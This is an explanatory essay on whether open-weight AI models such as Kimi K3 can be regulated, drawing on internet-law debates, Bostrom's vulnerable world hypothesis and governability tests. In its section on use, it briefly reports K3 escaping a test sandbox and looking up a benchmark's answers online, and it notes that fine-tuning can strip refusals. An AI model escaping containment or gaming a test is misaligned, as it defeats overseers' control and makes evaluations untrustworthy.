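# What makes a technology unregulable, and whether open-weight AI models qualify

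## What open-weight models are and at what stages they could be regulated

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence model whose developer has published its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, for anyone to download. Anyone with the file and suitable hardware can run the model without the developer knowing. As of December 2026, the best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, trail the best commercial ones by a few months. Some people in the AI policy debate conclude that open-weight AI is unregulable, meaning that no affordable and lawful rule would reduce the harm from it to a level that society accepts. People have at times said the same of encryption software, gene editing, drones and 3D-printed guns. Any rule has to act at one or more of the stages a model passes through between the developer's data centre and the user's screen, so judging whether open-weight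 AI is unregulable requires some knowledge of those stages and of what weights are.

### Weights, training, inference and fine-tuning

A language model is a mathematical function that takes in text and a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters. It outputs a probability for each token (a word or a fragment of one) that might come next. The software that does the arithmetic is small. Whatever the model has learned about grammar, chemistry or programming is stored in the weights, spread across them so that nobody can find a given fact by reading down the list. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026), an essay by a law professor at Fordham, defines weights as "the numerical parameters that encode what a trained model has learned".

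Training is the process that sets these numbers. They start out random. The computer feeds the model a passage, compares the predicted next token with the real one, and works out for every weight whether a slightly higher or lower value would have made the error smaller. Then it nudges each weight accordingly:

new weight = old weight − step size × slope of the error with respect to that weight

A large developer repeats this over trillions of tokens, on thousands of linked chips, for weeks or months. In post-training, the model first learns to imitate example answers. It then attempts tasks, and the computer adjusts the weights to favour whatever succeeded, which is called reinforcement learning. The International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that gains in ability increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after the initial training.

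Inference means running the finished model, whose weights no longer change, to get output from it. The model produces one token, adds it to the text, and runs again to produce the next. A single answer takes a tiny fraction of the computation used in training, but the machine must hold the weights in fast memory the whole time, and ordinary computers don't have enough of it for the largest models.

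Fine-tuning is training an existing model further to change its behaviour. The arithmetic is the same as in the original training, but fine-tuning starts from weights that already work and uses far fewer examples, so it costs far less than building the model did. The result is a new set of weights. A hospital might fine-tune a model on clinical notes, and somebody else might fine-tune the same model to stop it refusing requests for malware.

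Such refusals come from safeguards, which are training or filters meant to make a model turn down harmful requests. Refusal training changes the weights, so anyone who downloads them gets it too. Filters are separate programs that screen questions and answers on the company's own servers, and a person who downloads the weights can run the model without them. Moonshot AI, a startup in Beijing, recorded safeguards intervening when it compared its Kimi K3 model with American rivals on 80 programming tasks, some related to security. The model card, *Kimi K3* (the page of technical facts that accompanies the release), reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 refused one task and went to a fallback on 13, and that ten tasks set off the cyber guard on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

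### How open-weight models differ from services and from open-source software

Most people use AI through a website or app, which sends their text to the company's computers and returns an answer. The company keeps the model's weights and can log requests, close accounts, quickly add filters or withdraw the model. A model is closed if its maker offers it only in this way.

Kimi K3 was a closed model before it became an open-weight one. Moonshot announced it on 16 July 2026 and opened it to customers the same day through its own apps and its API, the interface through which other companies' programs can send it requests. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3 Tech Blog* promised the weights by 27 July. Until then, Axios noted in *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026), outside developers could not inspect, modify or run the model themselves. For those eleven days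 Moonshot had the same control over K3 that OpenAI has over its closed models, and it gave up that control when it published the weights.

The press often loosely calls open-weight models "open source". Open-source software comes as source code, which programmers can read, edit and rebuild. Weights are closer to the finished product than to the instructions for making it. Rebuilding a model requires the training data and training code, and most developers keep at least the data private. People's Daily Online's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026) acknowledges that for AI models "open source" mostly means open weights. The analyst firm RedMonk (2026) counts a model as fully open only if its licence is approved by the Open Source Initiative, which vets such licences. A developer can meet this test by publishing only the weights under an approved licence,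 without the training data.

Moonshot published more than the weights. Its release statement, which the Chinese financial site 华尔街见闻 carried as *Kimi K3开放日*, lists a technical report on the training method and three pieces of the software that supported the training, but no training data. Moonshot does not claim to have released the data, and in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* the programmer and blogger Willison (2026) credited the company with consistently writing "open weight" and never "open source" in its own materials.

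The distinction between "open-weight" and "open-source" matters less for regulation than it does to programmers, because anyone with the weights can run and alter the model whether or not the training data is public.

### Kimi K3 from training to use

K3 has 2.8 trillion weights. It is a "mixture of experts" model. Most of its layers divide their weights into 896 blocks and use only 16 of them for each token, so about 104 billion weights are active at a time. It accepts text and images, up to about a million tokens at once.

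The independent benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis (2026) tested K3 through Moonshot's service the day after the announcement. K3 scored 57 on the firm's Intelligence Index, third overall, behind Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol and about level with Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. The nearest open-weight models were GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Zhipu, at 51 and DeepSeek V4 Pro at 44. Both are much smaller than K3, with 753 billion and 1.6 trillion weights respectively. Moonshot also ranked K3 behind Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in its announcement. The ranking is from July, and both Moonshot and the makers of the closed models have released stronger models since.

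Moonshot is one of a handful of leading open-weight developers, all of them Chinese. On 1 December 2026 the American company Hugging Face, which runs the best-known website for sharing models, published a survey of the field. According to a summary on the Chinese news site Phoenix, 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2至5个月* (2026), Alibaba (whose models are called Qwen), Moonshot and DeepSeek hold most places among Hugging Face's most popular open models. The summary also puts the leading open models two to five months behind closed models with similar scores. Zhipu's models are similarly capable. Nvidia, Google and Meta also publish weights, but Chinese models took 41 percent of Hugging Face downloads over the year to July, according to the state news agency Xinhua, in *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026).

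Moonshot trained K3 on many chips because a model of this size does not fit on one. The training software spreads the model's expert blocks across the chips, which must constantly exchange results. MoonEP, one of the three tools Moonshot published, manages that traffic. Another, AgentENV, runs large numbers of sealed-off practice environments in which the model attempted tasks during reinforcement learning. In its statement, Moonshot described its supply of computing power as less than ample. The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China, and in July the White House accused the company of using banned ones.

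Release is the act of publishing the weights, and here it happened on 27 July. The licence, in the Hugging Face repository Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3*, lets anyone copy, run, fine-tune, pass on and even sell the model free of charge, with conditions for large businesses:

- A company that sells access to the model as a service must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before any commercial use, if it and its affiliates take in more than $20 million in any 12 months.
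- A product with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, must display the name "Kimi K3".

Neither condition applies to a company that uses the model only internally. The hosting condition is new; Willison notes that the licence for the previous generation, K2, added only the display rule to a standard open-source licence. On misuse, the K3 licence requires little beyond compliance with applicable law, and Moonshot disclaims all liability for the model and its output. These are Moonshot's own commercial terms, not government rules, and they protect its hosting business.

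People start copying a model as soon as its developer publishes the weights. Developers publish through model hubs, websites that store and distribute weights. The model card for Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* links to two of them, Hugging Face, which holds more than three million public models, and its Chinese counterpart ModelScope. The K3 files total 1.56 terabytes, which fits on a single consumer hard drive. They take up only about four and a half bits per weight because Moonshot trained the model to work with coarsely rounded numbers. Users can also keep their own copies on a hub, and one user's storage space holds a copy of K3. Moonshot cannot recall any of these copies.

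Few people who want to use K3 will run it at home. The page for Dell customers on Hugging Face lists one compatible machine, a server with Nvidia's B300 chips. Most users therefore go to a host, a company that runs the model on its own hardware and sells access. On the day of the release, Willison counted seven providers offering K3 through OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI services, most of them at Moonshot's own price of $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. NVIDIA (2026) added K3 to its trial service on 20 August, with a notice that the company neither owns nor developed the model. Like the developer of a closed model, a host sees the requests and can filter them or turn customers away, whether by choice or because the law requires it.

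Other people also change the models they download. Developers have built more than 170,000 models on Alibaba's Qwen, and governments and companies in Southeast Asia have built regional models on both American and Chinese bases. The original developer can keep training its model too. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the company's next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, as "a post-trained version of Kimi K3". Moonshot announced it on 23 October, and the weights were on Hugging Face by 5 November, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). Only the developer can remove material from a model's training, and only before release. This time Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks, according to Constantin (2026) in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. On Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, the released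 model solved 81 percent of the tasks, compared with 90.5 percent for a version trained with that material.

Use is the last stage, and the one at which harm usually occurs. A user may use the model for fraud or break-ins. The model may also do damage its user didn't ask for. In August, for example, K3 drew scrutiny after it got out of a sandbox, a sealed-off test environment, and looked up a benchmark's answers online. Both kinds of harm can happen on a host's servers, where the host has a record, or on a private machine, where no one but the user has one.

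### The legal instruments and where they act

Governments have several kinds of rule to choose from, and these differ mainly in the stage at which they act.

- Testing or a licence before release: the developer must have the model examined, or obtain official approval, before it publishes the weights, so the rule acts at release and binds the developer alone.
- Export control: the state forbids or licenses the transfer of goods or technology abroad, which acts at training when it covers chips, and at release and copying when it covers the weights themselves.
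- Duties on hosts: model hubs must take down certain files, or cloud companies must screen requests and check who their customers are, which acts at copying and hosting.
- A ban on possession: holding the weights becomes an offence in itself, which acts from the moment of copying and for as long as anyone keeps the file, including on a private machine.
- A ban on harmful use: the law punishes the fraud, the intrusion or the weapon whatever tool the offender used, which acts at use.
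- Liability: a court makes the developer, the host or the user pay for damage, which acts after the harm, though the prospect of paying can change what people do at every earlier stage.

The disclaimer in K3's licence only partly affects the last of these, because the victims of a K3 user's fraud never accepted Moonshot's terms.

Governments have already proposed or adopted some of these instruments for open weights. In October, China's commerce ministry proposed requiring developers to get approval before sharing frontier models abroad, although Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#25)*, note that the draft would automatically approve open-source technology. Washington has been considering liability for American companies that host Chinese models. According to Sharma, Congress has enacted only procurement rules, which keep certain models off government systems but leave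 everyone else free to download them.

K3's weights have been public since July, so a rule on releasing weights comes too late for that model but could still apply to its successors. A rule on hosts would reach the seven companies that offer K3 on OpenRouter, but not someone with a server and a copy of the weights.

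## What it means to call a technology unregulable

Calling a technology unregulable means claiming that no rule a government might try would work. This is a strong claim, and people often use the word when only a weaker one is true.

A technology may be unregulated simply because nobody has passed a law. In 2000 Onel de Guzman released the "Love Bug" virus from the Philippines and did billions of dollars of damage worldwide. Prosecutors never charged him. The Philippines had no law against releasing a virus, as Kerr (2007) notes in *Enforcing Law Online*, and the United States could extradite him only for something that was a crime in both countries. A Philippine statute against releasing viruses would have let prosecutors charge the next virus writer.

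Other harms are too small to be worth a rule. In the mid-1990s, some internet users mocked newcomers whose email addresses ended in ".aol". Johnson and Post (1996) thought in *Law And Borders* that online manners might come to discourage this. Enforcing a law against the mockery would have taken more police time than the harm justified.

A rule may also work but do too much harm. China's government filters all internet traffic that crosses its borders, deletes forbidden posts and sometimes arrests the people who write them. Kerr judged that this approach gets the most complete compliance, though at "extremely high social and economic cost", and that only totalitarian countries were likely to copy it. Other rules may be unlawful. The US Congress passed the Communications Decency Act to keep indecent material away from children online, and in 1997 the Supreme Court struck it down for violating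 the First Amendment.

A technology may still be regulable when one rule is too burdensome or unlawful, because a government can usually try others. A democracy that will not build a national firewall can still put duties on its own internet providers, and Congress can replace a statute that a court strikes down with a narrower one. A technology can also become regulable or unregulable without any change in the technology itself, for example if enforcement gets cheaper, a court reverses itself, or the public comes to accept more intrusive rules.

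### The debate over the internet in the 1990s

In the 1990s, people called the internet unregulable more often than any other technology. David Johnson and David Post made the best-known legal case for this, arguing that laws based on territory could not work online and would be illegitimate even if they did.

Johnson and Post called attempts to control the flow of messages across borders "likely to prove futile", at least for countries that wanted a share of global commerce. They argued that an internet address need not match any physical place, so a server whose name ends in ".uk" may be anywhere, and its users neither know nor care where. They added that far too many messages crossed borders for officials to inspect, and that someone determined to reach forbidden material could always make their connection appear to come from somewhere else.

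Johnson and Post illustrated the problem of legitimacy with Minnesota, whose attorney general had claimed the right to regulate gambling on foreign web pages that Minnesotans could open. If Minnesota could do that, Singapore and Iraq could regulate American companies on the same grounds, and every website would fall under every country's law at once. Johnson and Post proposed that courts treat cyberspace as a separate place. Its users and system operators would make their own rules, and states would defer to them except where vital local interests were at stake.

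In *Against Cyberanarchy* (1998), Goldsmith replied that both halves of this argument misjudged how law works. A country can enforce its law only against people who are present or own something there, whose home courts will honour its judgments, or whom it can extradite. Singapore therefore cannot enforce its law against most website owners. This answers much of the worry about legitimacy, but Goldsmith seems to concede the point about feasibility, since a publisher can move abroad and keep sending material into the country.

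Goldsmith answered that the state can act on whatever remains inside its borders. It can punish the local users who obtain illegal material, make local internet providers screen for it, or regulate the equipment and software that receive it. These measures don't stop everyone, but each makes the material harder and more expensive to get. "Regulation need not be perfect to be effective", Goldsmith wrote. His test was whether a rule makes an activity difficult or expensive enough to bring it under acceptable control. Governments had long treated foreign broadcasts this way, with mixed success.

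One of Goldsmith's cases gives some support to each side. In December 1995 the Bavarian justice ministry threatened to prosecute CompuServe, an online service with offices and staff in Germany, over discussion groups that broke German pornography law. CompuServe blocked the groups, but it had no way to block them for Germans alone, so subscribers all over the world lost them too. The threat worked, and it also imposed German law on people outside Germany. Goldsmith claimed only that states had the power and the right to regulate the internet, not that doing so was wise.

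Post (2002), in *Against “Against Cyberanarchy”*, answered that Goldsmith had ignored scale. A principle that works for a few cross-border cases may fail when nearly every case crosses a border. His evidence was a 1995 copyright dispute in which Dennis Erlich, a former Scientology minister turned critic, posted works by the church's founder to an online discussion group. Netcom, the internet company Erlich used, automatically copied the files as it passed them on, as did thousands of other computers. American copyright law treats copying as infringement whether or not the copier knows about it, so read literally, the law made Netcom liable. Judge Ronald Whyte refused to hold the company directly liable because the same reasoning would have made the operator of every computer that relayed the message worldwide liable too.

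Post extended the point to jurisdiction. He asked readers to imagine a world map with a light for every event that affects somebody in Singapore. In 1450, the lights would cluster around Singapore. In 1950, more would appear elsewhere, but one could still roughly guess the country's borders. For online events in 2002, the lights would be scattered across the globe. If every country may regulate whatever affects it, then every website is subject to dozens or hundreds of legal systems that its owner never consented to.

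This argument is stronger about fairness than about feasibility, so Goldsmith's point about costs still holds. A court could easily have collected damages from Netcom, and the judge rejected the rule because it would have reached too far. Most foreign websites also have no assets in Singapore to seize, so fewer laws overlap in practice than on Post's map.

Goldsmith and Tim Wu, another law professor, took that point further in *Who Controls the Internet?* (2006), the book that Kerr was reviewing. They told nine stories of governments imposing their will online. Much of their case depended on intermediaries (also called gatekeepers), the companies whose cooperation internet users need, such as internet providers, search engines and credit card firms. A government that cannot reach a foreign seller can tell card companies at home not to pay it. Users can get around such measures, but most don't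 bother.

Intermediaries also explain why moving offshore often fails. In 1999 promoters tried to turn Sealand, an abandoned concrete tower in the North Sea six miles from Britain, into a haven for companies escaping regulation. The venture failed partly because nobody would cooperate with the firms that based their services there. Large companies also have property to lose. In 2000 a French judge ordered Yahoo to keep French users away from auctions of Nazi goods. Yahoo said it could comply only by taking the auctions offline for everyone, and it did so with its French assets at risk.

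Yahoo's excuse soon became less convincing. By the time the book appeared, commercial services could identify a user's country with up to 99 percent accuracy, which weakened Johnson and Post's premise that nobody online can tell where anybody is. Their point about the determined user still held, because such a user could defeat these services fairly easily.

### Kerr's four factors

Kerr agreed that Goldsmith and Wu had refuted the idea that law is powerless online, but he objected that they never explained when law works and when it doesn't. He proposed four factors that determine this.

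He first considered whom the law regulates. Businesses are easier to regulate than individuals because they are easier to find and have money to lose, and the general public is easier to regulate than dedicated wrongdoers. A modest obstacle may persuade most people to comply, while a few committed people take it as a reason to look for a way around it.

Laws differ in how much compliance they need. Copyright law can work despite a good deal of piracy, as long as record companies sell enough music to make recording worthwhile, whereas Chinese censorship fails if millions of people get round it.

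Kerr also describes a technical contest between those who want a law enforced and those who want to evade it, again using copyright as his example. The internet made copying easy, so copyright owners put digital locks on their works. Users wrote programs that broke the locks, and the owners pressed Congress to ban the programs. Because either side can gain the advantage at any point, Kerr thought the success of an online law could be judged only in the near term.

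Enforcement also takes money and political support. A government can sue people, rewrite the law, promote technology that favours compliance or, like China, rebuild the network. How well a law works depends on which of these the government has the money and political support to do.

Law should therefore work best when it targets businesses rather than dedicated wrongdoers, needs only modest rather than near-perfect compliance, and relies on cheap measures that voters will accept. Kerr offered this only as a "modestly helpful guide". Other writers have proposed scoring systems for how governable a technology is.

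By this standard Goldsmith and Wu had chosen easy cases. Several of their stories involve corporations, others involve laws that need only modest compliance, and the Chinese one involves methods that few other countries would use. To make the point, Kerr imagined a book with the same title and nine opposite examples, all from the internet as it was in 2007:

- Outsiders constantly attack computers connected to the internet, yet American federal prosecutors charged only about a hundred people a year with hacking.
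- Nobody could prosecute the author of the Love Bug.
- About two-thirds of all email was spam.
- Viruses and other malicious software made up about 1 percent of email, and prosecutions for sending them were extremely rare.
- Sophisticated paedophiles could trade images through proxy servers and anonymous chatrooms with little fear of the police.
- The Russian mafia attacked computers on a massive scale from the former Soviet Union, with impunity.
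- Online gambling was illegal in every American state, but about two thousand sites took in some $6 billion from it.
- People went on sharing files in large numbers despite the copyright owners' lawsuits.
- Anyone could open an anonymous account and send threats that were very hard to trace.

Most of these involve people who are hidden, abroad or very determined, as Kerr's first factor would predict. These cases don't show that the law had no effect, since nobody knows how much hacking or spam there would have been without it. But Goldsmith and Wu count file-sharing as a success for the law, pointing to the lawsuits that brought down the file-sharing services Napster and Grokster, and to the rise of Apple's legal iTunes store. Kerr pointed to the millions who kept sharing files. Both were right about the facts, but whether the law succeeded depends on how much compliance copyright law needs.

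### Required compliance

Required compliance is the share of would-be violators a rule must stop to achieve its purpose. It can differ greatly between two harms from the same technology.

Suppose 10,000 people would misuse a technology, each doing $10,000 of damage, and a rule stops 99 percent of them, leaving 100. The rule cuts losses from $100 million to $1 million, which most governments would consider a great success.

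Now suppose instead that each misuser has a 1 percent chance of starting an epidemic. If *n* people remain and each has a chance *p* of starting one, independently of the others, then:

chance of at least one epidemic = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If a rule leaves each of 100 people with a 1 percent chance of causing an epidemic, it cuts the expected number of epidemics from about a hundred to about one. The chance of at least one epidemic is still 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63 percent.

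| Share of the 10,000 whom the rule stops | People left | Losses at $10,000 each | Chance of at least one epidemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10,000 | $100 million | almost 100% |
| 90% | 1,000 | $10 million | over 99.99% |
| 99% | 100 | $1 million | 63% |
| 99.9% | 10 | $100,000 | 10% |
| 99.99% | 1 | $10,000 | 1% |

A society that can tolerate $10 million in losses needs a rule that stops 90 percent of misusers. Keeping the chance of an epidemic to 1 percent or less requires a rule that stops 99.99 percent, a higher rate than any government achieves in enforcing an ordinary criminal law.

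The example probably overstates how well the rule works, because it treats the 100 who get through as typical of the 10,000. Real rules tend to stop careless and half-hearted people first, so those who get through are likely to be more capable and determined. If each of them had a 3 percent chance of starting an epidemic instead of 1 percent, the chance of at least one epidemic would be 95 percent.

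Whether a technology is regulable therefore depends on the specific harm as well as on the technology, so the answer for an open-weight model may differ from one misuse to another. Requiring the companies that host Kimi K3 to turn away fraudsters could be well worth doing even if a few fraudsters ran the model on their own servers. If the model could give someone decisive help in making a pathogen, the same requirement might be nowhere near enough if as many people got around it.

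### Bostrom's "easy nukes"

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers an extreme case, a technology that is both very easy to make and very destructive. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, and a bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both very hard to make. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a bomb had needed only a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery.

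Bostrom then considers the obvious rules. Szilard could ask other physicists to keep quiet, but he would persuade few of them without giving reasons, and giving reasons would spread the secret. The American government could ban nuclear research, but the physicists forced out of their work would figure out why, and foreign scientists would make the discovery themselves. It could close glass factories, but old glass would remain available for a long time, and no civilisation can do without metal. The threat of punishment would not deter everyone either. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the "apocalyptic residual", people who would cause mass destruction even at high cost to themselves. In a world of eight billion, that is more than 8,000 people. A rule that stopped 99 percent of them would leave more than 80, each able to destroy a city.

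Real nuclear weapons differ from this mainly because they need a material that is hard to produce. The American bomb designer Ted Taylor believed that anybody who had the plutonium could easily build a crude bomb. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, observes that nobody knows an easy way to produce plutonium and that states control its distribution under the non-proliferation treaty. Rules on a scarce material can work even when the design is simple. Only nine states have nuclear weapons, and as far as anyone knows no private group has ever had one.

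Bostrom also varies the two quantities separately. Under "moderately easy nukes", five semi-skilled people need a year to build one small bomb. Some cities might suffer, but most would probably survive, and he doubts that this would threaten civilisation. Under "moderately easy bio-doom", the same group could spend a year making a germ that kills billions from a single release. He expects that civilisation would then last only a few years. The work is equally hard in both cases, so the difference in expected outcome comes from the size of the harm.

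He considers four general remedies. He thinks halting technological progress would be unrealistic and ruinous, though he favours holding back particular lines of work, such as cheaper methods of enriching uranium. He also thinks changing people's motives would not help much. He guesses that halving the apocalyptic residual might cut the risk by only 5 or 10 percent, because with some technologies a single user would be enough to cause disaster. The other two remedies are policing good enough to stop almost every attempt before it happens, and global governance strong enough to make every state take part, since one state that refused would leave all the others exposed.

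Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" to show what the policing might involve. Everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, AI software watches the recordings for suspicious behaviour, and officers at monitoring stations can send a drone or a police unit. He calculates that at $140 per person per year the system would cost less than 1 percent of world output. The loss of liberty would be a far greater burden than the expense, and most constitutions would forbid the system. Yet he expects that the public would demand something like it after the loss of a few great cities. A rule against a greater harm needs higher compliance, but people will also accept more expense and intrusion to enforce it. However, such a system would take years to build, and the dangerous discovery might leave only days to respond.

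Bostrom claims only that nobody should be confident such a technology doesn't exist. He says he leaves aside most of the drawbacks of surveillance and global governance, which his critics have concentrated on. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a post on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson objects that extreme and unlikely cases make a bad basis for policy. He adds that he has seen no data showing that small groups are becoming more destructive over time. The lack of such data is a fair challenge to anyone who says the world is already growing more vulnerable, but a weaker reply to Bostrom's main argument, because a steady past record gives little warning of a sudden discovery.

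Other critics worry about the proposed remedies. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, opposes worldwide surveillance because it would make totalitarianism more likely, perhaps permanently. Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, goes further and suggests that totalitarian rule creates people who want to destroy the world. His leading example is a character in a Chinese science fiction novel who invites an alien invasion after Red Guards beat her father to death. The idea is plausible, but a novel is weak evidence for it. He also objects that Bostrom's remedies come too late, and wants researchers to map possible technologies in advance so that governments know which ones to avoid. Nielsen takes the danger more seriously than he once did and is looking for a remedy that would keep most of the benefits of a liberal society,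 including those of science.

Maxwell Tabarrok's objection applies most directly to required compliance. In *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, also on the forum, he argues that surveillance is neither sufficient nor necessary to prevent pandemics, because a state that watches everyone might not use that power for prevention, and good vaccines or protective equipment could work without it. Other forum users replied that Bostrom was analysing the panopticon more than recommending it, and that his definition already assumes a technology against which ordinary protection fails.

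The reply is correct as a reading of Bostrom, but Tabarrok's point matters for real technologies, where nobody knows in advance whether protection will fail. In the epidemic example, if vaccines cut each misuser's chance of starting an epidemic from 1 percent to 0.1 percent, the rule that stops 99 percent of misusers would leave a 10 percent chance of an epidemic instead of 63 percent, with no better enforcement. But as one of Tabarrok's critics pointed out, a defence may have to be in place everywhere and all the time, while the weapon needs to work only once.

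## Tests proposed for whether a technology can be governed

Plutonium is clearly easier to control than software because it is scarce and easy to detect. Most technologies fall somewhere in between, and several scholars have listed features that make a technology easier or harder to govern. These lists mostly describe the technology itself, whereas Kerr's four factors mostly describe a law and the people it targets. The scholars were working on different problems, from biological weapons to computer chips, and their lists sometimes lead to opposite conclusions about the same technology.

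### Scoring risk and governability

Jonathan Tucker, an American specialist in chemical and biological weapons, recruited experts to study 14 new technologies in biology, chemistry and neuroscience. Tucker (2010), in *Double-Edged Innovations*, published the first results for a US defence agency. A book, *Innovation, Dual Use, and Security*, followed in 2012, with a final chapter by Tucker and Kirk Bansak. The experts rated each technology high, medium or low on nine features. Four of these measure the risk of misuse:

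- Ease of misuse: how much expertise a misuser needs, including tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and cannot write down.
- Accessibility: whether non-specialists can get the technology, and at what price.
- Size of harm: the deaths, injuries, economic costs and disruption that misuse could cause.
- Imminence: how soon somebody could misuse it.

The other five measure governability:

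- Embodiment: hardware is easier to control than know-how, which people can pass on undetected.
- Maturity: control is easiest when a product is about to reach the market or has just done so. Earlier, nobody can judge the risk, and later too many people have the product.
- Convergence: a technology that combines many disciplines involves more professional communities, each with its own habits.
- Rate of advance: rules have trouble keeping up with fast progress.
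- International diffusion: the more countries have the technology, the more governments must agree on the rules.

Tucker averaged the ratings within each group. He thought binding law could work for highly governable technologies, voluntary guidelines for moderately governable ones, and little more than codes of conduct for the rest.

In the 2012 book, only chemical micro process devices scored high on both risk and governability. These miniature reactors could make nerve agents in a small, easily hidden plant, but they are physical goods that only about twenty companies sold in 2010. In the 2010 report, DNA shuffling, which recombines pieces of genes to breed new variants, scored high on risk but low on governability, because it needs only basic skills and ordinary laboratory equipment.

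Michael Moodie reviewed the book in the Arms Control Association's *Managing the Security Risks of Emerging Technologies*. He thought the scores were unavoidably subjective and did not fault the team for this, but he wondered whether an equally expert group would have reached the same scores. The answer matters because Tucker and Bansak wanted a new government office to use this method to set priorities.

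The project's history suggests that Moodie was right to worry. The 2010 report also scored a second technology, the synthesis of viral genomes, high on both counts. Its five governability ratings were one high, three medium and one low, which average to medium, but the report rated its overall governability high. By 2012 viral genome synthesis had dropped out of the top group, and the development of psychoactive drugs had risen from low governability to at least medium. The ratings are therefore more useful as a checklist than as a measurement.

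Some of the categories are also hard to apply. Sprinkle (2013), in a review also titled *Innovation, Dual use, and Security*, notes that one contributor objected to the embodiment feature because DNA is both information and a physical substance. Model weights pose a similar problem, since they are pure information but do nothing without hardware.

### Telling military uses from civilian ones

In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) set out to explain why states can limit some weapons by treaty but not others. They rated 24 modern military technologies on two features. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell a military use from a civilian one. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology. Some technologies changed category over time, so the study has 29 cases.

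One proposed test is whether states can inspect for cheating without exposing too many secrets. If a weapon looks like a civilian product, states need close inspections to catch cheating. If the technology is widely used, close inspections also reveal many other military and commercial secrets to a rival. A treaty can survive one of these problems but rarely both.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
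| Military version easy to recognise | Two cases, including long-range missiles after 1970. Treaties met few technical obstacles. | Sixteen cases, including warships, aircraft and tanks. States often reached treaties, but relied on their own intelligence or restricted what inspectors could see. |
| Military version hard to recognise | Six cases. Nuclear, chemical and early biological weapons got treaties. Early firearms, early rockets and hypersonic vehicles did not. | Five cases: cyber weapons, drones, motor vehicles, modern biotechnology and space technology after 1970. Only biotechnology got a treaty, and it lacks effective verification. |

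Missiles show that a technology can move between these groups. In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on long-range missiles. Military and space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites, so the Americans wanted to inspect both, and the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s the Soviets were putting missiles in underground silos, while their space rockets had grown larger and still took off from well-known pads. The Americans dropped their demand for inspections, and the two countries agreed to limits. Vaynman and Volpe credit these visible differences more than better spy satellites for this change.

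By contrast, three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed. By the late 1970s, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it. The Soviets wanted a ban to cover the American Space Shuttle, which the Americans considered civilian. Inspections might have settled such disputes, but in 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that they could expose sensitive information.

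The missile and space cases are persuasive because each follows one technology through a change while the two superpowers involved stay the same. The wider pattern is weaker evidence because the best and worst groups together contain only seven cases, and Vaynman and Volpe did the rating themselves, already knowing how the negotiations had turned out.

They expect artificial intelligence to join the worst group. The difference between a military AI system and a civilian one may lie deep in its code, which states will not want to show to rivals. They suggest rules on behaviour instead of possession, though states could then act only after the damage was done. Their pessimism is about treaties between rival states. A government regulating companies on its own territory can demand access that it would never grant to a foreign inspector.

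### Computing power

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, proposed a test for one input to AI, the chips that train and run models. They argued that computing power is governable because it has four properties:

- It is detectable: training a leading model takes thousands of chips in large, power-hungry data centres.
- It is excludable: a supplier can refuse to sell someone a chip, whereas nobody can easily take back published information.
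- It is quantifiable: officials can count chips and work out how much computation they perform.
- Its supply is concentrated: a handful of companies design and make the most advanced chips.

In an appendix, Vaynman and Volpe give semiconductors and high-performance computers the worst rating on both of the features they assess. That rating is compatible with controls on chip sales, which are a different kind of rule. An inspector cannot tell by looking at a chip whether it will guide missiles or recommend films, so a treaty that banned only military chips would be very hard to check. A rule on who may buy ten thousand advanced chips does not depend on telling these uses apart, and requires only a short list of sellers and a way to count the chips.

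### The stages of spread

Acquiring a technology is only the first step in using it. Montgomery, a political scientist at Reed College who studies nuclear proliferation, divides the process into four stages in *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies* (2025).

1. Diffusion: new users gain access. Export controls, sabotage and better monitoring can limit this.
2. Adoption: they put the technology into production or wide use. Missing tacit knowledge, complexity and a weak industrial base get in the way.
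3. Integration: they rebuild existing systems around it. Poor management or a lack of motive may stop them.
4. Stabilisation: other states respond with norms, arms control and other measures that contain the effects.

Montgomery tested this on the network of A.Q. Khan, who took centrifuge plans from the European enrichment company Urenco for Pakistan's nuclear programme and later supplied Iran, Libya and North Korea. Centrifuges enrich uranium for reactors or bombs, so the spread of technology should have made a large difference in this case.

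The centrifuge plans that Khan took from Urenco were incomplete, and Urenco had already abandoned the design. Montgomery cites an estimate that Pakistan needed six years to develop its eventual centrifuge, while countries that developed simpler machines of their own took two years on average. Khan himself said that Iran and Libya lacked the infrastructure and trained people. His customers also used the same parts, which helped American and British intelligence trace the shipments and infiltrate the network. Montgomery concludes that the leak slowed proliferation overall.

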